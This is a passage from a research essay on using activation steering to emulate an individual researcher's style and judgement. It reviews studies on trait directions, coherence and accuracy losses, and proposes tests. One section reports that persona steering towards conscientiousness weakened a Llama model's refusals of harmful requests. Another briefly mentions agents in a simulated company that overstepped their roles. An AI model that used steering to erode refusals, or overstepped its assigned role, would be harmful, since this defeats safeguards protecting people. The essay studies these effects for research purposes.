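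All of an author's directions shared a large component, which Tran and colleagues call the authorship backbone. When they removed it, the remainders, or *residuals*, averaged 63% of the length of the original directions, and 60% of the pairs of residuals pointed in partly opposite directions. Suppose the direction for tone is (4, 3) and the one for structure is (4, −3). The backbone is (4, 0), and the residuals are (0, 3) and (0, −3), each 60% of the original length of 5. Averaging the two directions gives (4, 0), which keeps the backbone but loses everything specific to tone or structure.

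Steering a 3-billion-parameter Llama model along the backbone alone scored 0.267 on a measure of similarity to the author's style. Adding the residuals raised the score to 0.339, and adding them in reverse lowered it to 0.153. The residuals alone scored −0.166, so they helped only in combination with the backbone. Tran and colleagues combined the directions with a method that gives more weight to components that are large or that agree with the other aspects. This method worked better than plain averaging.

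The backbone is shared by the different aspects of one author's sample, not by all authors. Part of it may still be less personal than the name suggests. A language model wrote every rewrite, so the backbone could partly represent the difference between the author and that model, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge.

In 61.6% of the comparisons on Reddit posts where people had a preference, they chose the output of a version based on Qwen3 4B over that of a small model trained to imitate style. This suggests that one averaged direction is too simple to capture a person's style, but that several directions, carefully merged, can capture a fair amount of it.

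The aspects closest to reasoning were the hardest to isolate. GPT-4.1 checked which aspect had changed most in each rewrite. It was the intended one in 98.5% of rewrites meant to change vocabulary, 63.5% of those meant to change perspective, and only 25.5% of those meant to change structure. The figure for structure was low because reorganising an argument usually changes its wording and tone too. A direction for how a researcher structures an argument would therefore probably contain a lot besides structure.

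Style imitation of this kind also does not test judgement, by design. The model has to rewrite a finished text without changing its message, so even a perfect system could make a bad review sound exactly like the researcher's own.

### Decisions and talk

Strategic games offer a better test of judgement, because each answer contains a choice that researchers can score separately from the prose. Sun and Zhang found that steering towards altruism with their vector made the model give away more money and explain its choices differently. In the Dictator Game, the model used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer when steered away from altruism and almost never when steered towards it, while its use of "kind" rose from 0 to 1.1 times.

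In another game, the model had cost the other player $100 and decided how much compensation to pay. Between no steering and the strongest setting, its altruism rating tripled, but its payment rose by only half. Steering towards forgiveness made some choices *less* forgiving in the betrayal game and in games about punishing the other player and choosing a partner. With very strong steering, the model's stated reasons sometimes did not match its decision. Judging the steering by the model's prose would have overestimated its effect on the payment and, in the forgiveness cases, got the direction of the effect wrong.

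Altruism steering clearly changed decisions, which is evidence against the view that vectors affect only tone. But those decisions were about how much to give, which measures altruism almost directly, so it is easy to see why steering changed them. Choosing which of two experiments to run isn't tied to any one trait in this way.

Suppose a model scores each experiment with a weighted sum of the numbers in its activation and approves any experiment that scores above 5. Three experiments score 3, 4 and 6. Constant addition adds the same vector to every activation, so it changes every score by the same amount. If it raises each score by 1.5, the scores become 4.5, 5.5 and 7.5, and the model approves two experiments instead of one. No steering strength could make the model score the first experiment above the third.

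In real models, later layers can respond to the same push differently for different experiments, so steering can change how the model ranks the experiments as well as the threshold. A sceptical model might also spend more of its answer looking for flaws and find one it would otherwise have missed. But the example shows why generosity or strictness should be easier to steer than taste. A researcher's colleagues could adjust for her strictness themselves and need her mainly for how she ranks experiments.

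### Dividing the work between prompt and steering

Using a few directions is most plausible when the papers, reviews and notes in the prompt supply the researcher's knowledge, and steering only keeps her manner and dispositions from slipping. Lu and colleagues' role map has a small number of components, which suggests that broad differences in character are fairly simple. This supports the division, as does the good result for personality traits in Bas and Novak's study.

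Some evidence suggests that text can supply part of a person's research direction. *MirrorMind* (2025) builds a memory from a scientist's publications, with searchable passages, summaries of how the person's interests changed, and a map of favoured concepts and ways of reasoning. The model receives this memory through the prompt, without steering. In a test with 200 real authors, models picked each author's next paper from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Compared with using no memory system, adding this memory raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 37.4% to 49.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 42.1% to 52.4%.

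Much of the improvement came from having any good memory system. The best general-purpose ones, which have no special model of the author's reasoning, reached 46.8% with Qwen and 47.5% with GPT-4o mini. Predicting a researcher's next paper also differs from predicting her judgement, because a paper's subject depends on funding, co-authors and what she has already started. A model can predict it fairly well by assuming that she will continue with the same topic.

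Giving a model general knowledge of a field seems to help less. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models read research papers dated up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals for new work. The study compared these with papers that people in four fields published in 2026. For each human paper, an LLM judge checked whether similar proposals matched its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, among other things. The proposals scored only about 18% as high as the human papers did when matched with one another.

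The models often found the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Neither giving them a map of the field's popular tasks and methods nor generating up to 17 times as many proposals narrowed the gap much. Experts who compared proposals and papers without knowing which was which rated the proposals closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

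Zhong and colleagues studied communities, so a prompt full of one researcher's own work might do better. But the weakness they found was in turning a promising research direction into a good approach, which is where an emulated researcher would need to show judgement. If the model lacks that ability, steering it to be more sceptical or curious is unlikely to provide it.

The persona components that Lu and colleagues found explained only about a fifth to a third of the variance in activations across the Assistant's ordinary replies. This suggests that a lot lies outside persona directions, but a component's share of the variance doesn't measure how much it affects the answer. Suppose one number in an activation tracks the topic and has a standard deviation of 10, while another tracks whether the model believes a result and has a standard deviation of 1. The second number accounts for about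 1% of their combined variance, yet it could decide every review. The replies also all came from one character, so the dataset contained little variation in persona. Judgement could lie inside the persona components, outside them or in the way later layers combine the two.

There is better evidence for dividing the work this way than for expecting trait directions to represent the whole person, but the division carries a risk. When a prompted character fades, her manner and judgement may fade together, and her colleagues can take the change in manner as a warning. If steering keeps her blunt and sceptical while her judgement returns to the model's default, they lose that warning.

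### Testing judgement on unseen problems

Comparing a steered model with a living researcher on problems that neither has seen would settle the question. A short search of preprints turned up no such test. Several studies come close without using steering. *PreScience* (2026) gives a model the names of a paper's authors and its most important references, and asks it to predict the title and abstract. This tests whether the model can predict what a group published rather than one member's opinion of an idea.

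*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024) comes closer. Leaders of research groups rated how interesting they found ideas that GPT-4 had written for them from their own papers, and language models then predicted which of two ideas had received the higher rating. However, the prompt for this task pairs ideas written for two different researchers. A model could do well by recognising ideas with general appeal, or researchers who tend to give high ratings, without capturing any one researcher's taste.

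A more direct test could borrow its format from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). In that study, researchers read pairs of ideas in their own area, predicted which would work better and explained why, taking about nine minutes per pair. Even experts found this difficult, and a faithful copy of a researcher has to reproduce her mistakes as well. The test should therefore measure how often the copy agrees with the researcher, and separately how often each is right.

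Suppose ten researchers each read 200 pairs of unpublished proposals and choose which experiment they would run first. They repeat 40 of the pairs a month later, since nobody can expect a model to agree with a researcher more often than she agrees with herself. At nine minutes per pair, this takes each of them about 36 hours. A few colleagues in the same field judge the same pairs. The team builds its directions from older decisions and then has five versions of the model choose:

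- the default Assistant
- the model with her papers, reviews and notes in the prompt
- the same prompt, with steering along her directions
- the same prompt, with equally strong steering along a colleague's directions
- the same prompt, with equally strong steering along random directions

The most informative pairs of proposals are those on which the researcher disagrees with most of her colleagues. If she and her colleagues agree on 70% of the pairs, a model could match her choices on 70% without representing anything specific to her. If steering with her directions improves the model's agreement with her on the disputed pairs and steering with a colleague's doesn't, her directions capture some of her judgement. If both help equally, they probably just make the model less like the Assistant. Because the model only chooses between two proposals, sounding like her doesn't raise its score.

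The test would need more than one researcher. Suppose steering changes 30 of the model's 200 choices, 20 towards the researcher's and 10 away. Agreement rises by five percentage points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The same proportions across ten researchers, 200 changes towards and 100 away, would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The team could also repeat the test with one, five and twenty directions to see roughly how many are needed before agreement stops improving.

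The test should give each version some of the pairs in a fresh session and others after several hundred steps of real research, with the pairs assigned at random. Steering might add nothing to a good prompt in the first hour but slow the loss of agreement later. In that case, the directions would help preserve her judgement, which the prompt had supplied.

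## What steering costs in capability and coherence

Steering could bring a model's decisions closer to the researcher's and still make it worse at research. If the model picks the experiment she would pick but then gets the analysis wrong, her colleagues gain little. How much worse the model gets depends on how strong the steering is, where in the network it is applied and which tokens it affects.

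### How a push does damage

Strong steering can make the text incoherent by giving the later layers activations unlike those that occurred in training. It also adds whatever else the direction encodes, such as the political content in the sarcasm vector.

Steering can weaken other information in an activation even when the direction contains only the trait, because Llama and Qwen models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and steering adds 10 units at right angles to it. The new length is 14.1, so after rescaling, the original content is 71% of the size it would have been without steering. If steering adds 20 units, the figure is 45%.

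One remedy is to limit how strongly each token is steered. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets this limit using activations recorded on prompts where the model already shows the target behaviour. The method compresses these activations to a few dimensions and measures how far any other activation lies from their centre, scaled by how much they vary in each direction. It then applies the largest push that keeps the steered activation within the distance that contains 95% of the recorded ones.

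Suppose the examples centre on (7, 5), with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and the limit is 2 standard deviations from the centre. Steering pushes activations to the right. An activation at (2, 5) can move 9 units, to (11, 5). An activation at (2, 5.8) is 1.6 standard deviations above the centre, so it can move only 7.4 units. An activation at (2, 7) is 4 standard deviations above the centre, so no push to the right can bring it within the limit. The method moves it 5 units, to (7, 7), the point closest to the centre that it can reach.

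Vogels and colleagues compared four methods on seven sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, using six models. Their own method had an average rank of 1.67, and constant addition had average ranks of 2.52 and 3.07 at two strengths. Each question needs only a one-token answer, so the results are weak evidence about long text. The rule also aims for the far edge of the range, (11, 5) in the example, whereas a typical case is at (7, 5). For an emulated researcher, a target nearer the middle would be less likely to produce a caricature.

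### Accuracy under feature steering

Feature steering changes a few sparse-autoencoder features instead of adding a persona vector. These features are the kind of dictionary directions that Danilov and colleagues studied. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how feature steering affects performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They used Goodfire's Auto Steer tool, which takes a request such as "be funny", generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them and chooses a new value for each.

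They took three questions from each subject and had two Llama models reason step by step before answering. They combined every question with 14 behaviours, including humorous, concise, sceptical and motivational, and requested each behaviour through the prompt, through Auto Steer or through both. GPT-4o-mini scored coherence and behaviour from 1 to 5:

| Method | 8B: accuracy | 8B: coherence | 8B: behaviour | 70B: accuracy | 70B: coherence | 70B: behaviour |
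|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 64.1% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 85.5% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 | 3.0 | 86.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 73.4% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 79.0% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

Compared with prompting, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 13.5 in the larger one, while improving behaviour by less than half a point. The loss varied widely by trait. Steering the 8B model to be educational and accessible cut its accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing would give with four options, while steering it to be concise left it at 60.8%. The models already scored about 4 or more for being sceptical and analytical without being asked, so an emulated researcher might need little steering towards that trait on exam questions.

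Coherence and accuracy correlated at about 0.3 in both models. The least coherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent ones 70% to 90%. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts reasoning as well as prose. They may be right, but the correlation pools steered and unsteered answers, so it could appear even if steering damaged the two separately. They also counted an answer as wrong when the model left out the required answer tag, which it often did in garbled text. Coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variance in accuracy, so fluent prose is weak evidence of a correct answer.

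The study tested one tool at its default strength. A lower strength might have impaired the model much less, though it would presumably have changed the behaviour less too.

### Collapse that an exam can miss

Steering can also make a model's text incoherent while barely changing its exam scores. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) added persona vectors for six traits, such as humorous, passionate and sycophantic, to the residual streams of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. But MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

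Other standard tests were not much better at detecting the collapse. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is according to the unsteered model. In Qwen, it worsened by similar amounts in both steering directions, even though the effect on coherence differed between them. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell modestly, even though coherence had already collapsed at weaker steering. Vogels and colleagues use perplexity to judge whether steered text is plausible, so anyone adopting their method should check coherence separately.

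The disagreement about MMLU probably comes from how the two groups ran it. Sprejer and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning, so steering could disrupt it over many tokens. Izawa and colleagues steered only the tokens of the reply. If the reply was little more than a letter, the model processed the whole question without steering and generated very few tokens with it.

How much steering degrades capability and coherence may depend more on how far it moves the model from its usual behaviour than on whether it amplifies or suppresses a trait. Steering a model away from humour when its prompt asks for humour returns it to its default. Suppressing the Assistant's agreeableness in an emulated researcher moves the model away from its default, so it could do as much damage as amplifying the researcher's bluntness.

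### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the collapse comes from steering the residual stream, which mixes information from all earlier layers. They looked for a narrower place to steer among the *attention heads*, small units within each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

To find the attention heads responsible for a trait, researchers computed a persona vector from each head's output and took its dot product with the persona vector for the layer's whole attention output. Suppose a layer has two heads with persona vectors (2, 5) and (1, −1), which sum to (3, 4) for the layer. The first head scores 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. The second scores 1 × 3 − 1 × 4 = −1, so it slightly opposes the trait.

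Three attention heads in layer 20 of Qwen, and three in layer 14 of Llama, scored highly for every trait. When Izawa and colleagues switched off high-scoring heads in Qwen, starting with layer 20, the traits weakened even though the prompt still included instructions to show them. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed about the same.

Steering only these heads gave the best trade-off in 20 of 24 combinations of model, trait and direction. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads could reach an average trait score of 60.7 while keeping coherence at 80 or above, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream at the end of the layer. The main exceptions were in amplifying harmful traits in Llama, where steering the residual stream just after attention worked better.

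The results are consistent with steering the residual stream amplifying unrelated information, but they don't establish it. In Qwen, steering the stream scored 29.6 for humour just after attention and 17.8 at the end of the layer. The stream contains nearly the same mixture of information at both points, so something else probably explains the difference. In two larger models, Izawa and colleagues found similar heads in several layers instead of one, so locating them may take more work as models grow.

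### Benchmarks for the three steering rules

Conditional rules reduce the harm to capability and coherence by leaving some tokens unsteered. Herbster and colleagues tested how well this preserves capability, using the settings they had chosen for honesty and compassion. They ran MMLU; MT-Bench, in which an LLM judge scores 80 multi-turn conversations; and AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's.

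Constant addition lowered all three scores in Llama 3.3 70B, and mirroring preserved them best. The table gives accuracy on MMLU:

| Rule | Honesty steering | Compassion steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Constant addition | about 69% | about 75% |
| Target projection | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirroring | 78.9% | 82.1% |

Target projection lost 16 points under honesty steering because Llama's ordinary exam text fell around or below the honesty boundary. The rule moved each token below it to a target 36 standard deviations above the honest answers' mean. (These are standard deviations of whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens.)

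If the boundary is 5 and honest answers average 7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the target is 10.6, and target projection moves a neutral token at 4.9 by 5.7. Mirroring, at the strength of 4 used for honesty, moves the same token by only 0.8. Qwen3.6-27B lost only about 0.6 points under target projection at the same strength. This supports the view that Llama's loss came from its badly placed boundary and not from the rule alone.

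Some of mirroring's advantage may come from weaker steering, since at these settings it raised Llama's honesty less than the other two rules did. But a third test suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama away from insulting people, mirroring scored 79.0 for avoiding insults, only slightly below constant addition's 85.0. On AlpacaEval, constant addition at the same strength won only 6% of comparisons with the unsteered model, while mirroring won about half, which means no loss in response quality.

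In that test, the judge still gave constant addition 90.5 out of 100 for coherence. Herbster and colleagues measured coherence and AlpacaEval at slightly different layers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that grammatical, well-organised text can be much less useful than the text it replaces.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, activation capping also barely changed benchmark scores. None of the three rules Herbster and colleagues tested measurably slowed the model.

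### Varying the strength by token

Comparing steering methods at equal coherence keeps a method from looking better just because it steers less. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, make this comparison for a method that learns how strongly to steer each token. They first measured how a written instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, changes a model's activations. They had a model write a reply under the instruction, processed the same reply without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas adding a constant steering vector changes every token equally.

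Their method imitates the uneven pattern:

h ← h + α · max(0, ⟨h,w⟩ + b) · v

Here, v is the steering vector and α sets the overall strength. The vector w and the number b determine how much steering each token gets. For example, if w is (1, 0) and b is −3, a token with activation (2, 4) gets none, and a token with activation (5, 4) gets twice as much as one with activation (4, 4). Training adjusts v, w and b until the steered activations resemble those that a successful instruction produced.

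The fairest comparison is with constant addition at the same layer, trained in the same way, because it isolates the benefit of varying the strength. The table gives trait scores out of 100 at a coherence of 80, averaged over three harmful traits:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from a difference of means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Constant, trained | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
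| Varying by token, trained | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

Varying the strength added 10 to 12 points. Training the vector helped even more in the Llama models but not in Qwen.

Prompted models scored above 80 on coherence. At the same coherence as prompting, steering with a strength that varied by token scored 66.8, 74.7 and 60.9, while prompting scored 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6, respectively. Steering every layer instead of one matched or beat prompting, but varying the strength then made little difference.

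A team would probably combine steering with a prompt, and the effect on coherence depends on the model. Heyman and Vandeputte added single-layer, token-varying steering to written formatting instructions. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of instructions the model followed rose from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no change in coherence. In Mistral 7B, it rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

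Their analysis also suggests a weakness in activation capping. They argue that evening out the projection across tokens does not imitate the effect of an instruction. Capping partly evens it out, because it lifts every low token to the same floor. An instruction to be sceptical might leave the tokens of an equation almost unchanged, however low their projection. A learned steering strength could do the same, but a cap would raise every one that fell below the floor.

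### Safety side effects

Capability benchmarks do not test whether a model still refuses harmful requests. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models complied with such requests when given personalities, built mostly from the Big Five traits, through prompts or steering. With prompts, broadly the same personalities were risky in all four standard models, but the risks from steering differed between models, and the results with prompts did not predict them.

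In Llama 3.1 8B, a conscientious and agreeable character was among the safest when prompted but the least safe when steered. Li and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is that this model's direction for conscientiousness points partly away from its direction for refusal. They offer this explanation for one model, and steering had much less effect on safety in some of the others.

A team that plans to steer an emulated researcher towards conscientiousness should test refusals in the steered model itself, with the directions and strengths it plans to use. Such a character would usually be conscientious, so the team could easily assume that steering towards that trait is harmless.

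### Measures that matter for research

Many of these tests require only a single-letter answer, a short calculation or a few paragraphs. A researcher also has to sustain long arguments, write correct code, find mistakes in other people's work and judge how confident to be.

Losses too small to detect on short problems would show up in long proofs, because errors accumulate. If each step is right 99.9% of the time without steering and 99.8% of the time with it, accuracy on five-step problems would fall from 99.5% to 99.0%, which a test with 1,000 problems would probably miss. In a 500-step proof with no checking, the chance of making no errors would fall from 61% to 37%. The closest test so far among these studies is GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark that Lu and colleagues ran under activation capping, but its problems take only a few steps. A better test would use software-checkable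 proofs and report success separately for short and long ones.

Yang and colleagues tested steering on code in a more realistic setting, a simulated software company. Steering agents when they were likely to overstep their roles raised the quality of the finished software. Steering can therefore improve the work when it prevents a lapse that would have done more harm than the steering itself. However, their score measured only whether the code was complete, ran well and matched the request, and research code can do all three and still produce a wrong number. A team should check results against known answers that the model cannot see.

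Finding errors is closer to what colleagues want from an emulated researcher. Yang and colleagues' system included a code reviewer, but the quality of the finished software doesn't show how many mistakes the reviewer caught. A direct test would plant flaws in some papers and leave others sound. Suppose the unsteered model objects to 30 of 50 flawed papers and 5 of 50 sound ones, and steering towards scepticism raises those numbers to 40 and 20. The steered model is worse at telling flawed papers from sound ones, though a count of flaws found would make it look better. Its d′, the measure of separation that Braun used for activations, falls from about 1.5 to 1.1.

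The last measure is *calibration*, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the researcher says she is 90% sure of each of 100 claims, about 90 should be true. Steering could change how confident a model sounds without changing how often it is right. Sprejer and colleagues steered towards being "authoritative and confident", but they measured accuracy, coherence and behaviour, not calibration. The capability benchmarks that Lu and colleagues and Herbster and colleagues ran don't measure it either. A team could test it with little extra work by asking for a probability with each answer to an existing exam.

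If steering damages proofs or code but helps with decisions, a team could steer while the model chooses an experiment or reviews a draft, then switch steering off while it does algebra or writes code. Some of steering's influence would remain in the key-value cache unless the team reprocessed the transcript without steering before each technical task, which would take some computing time.
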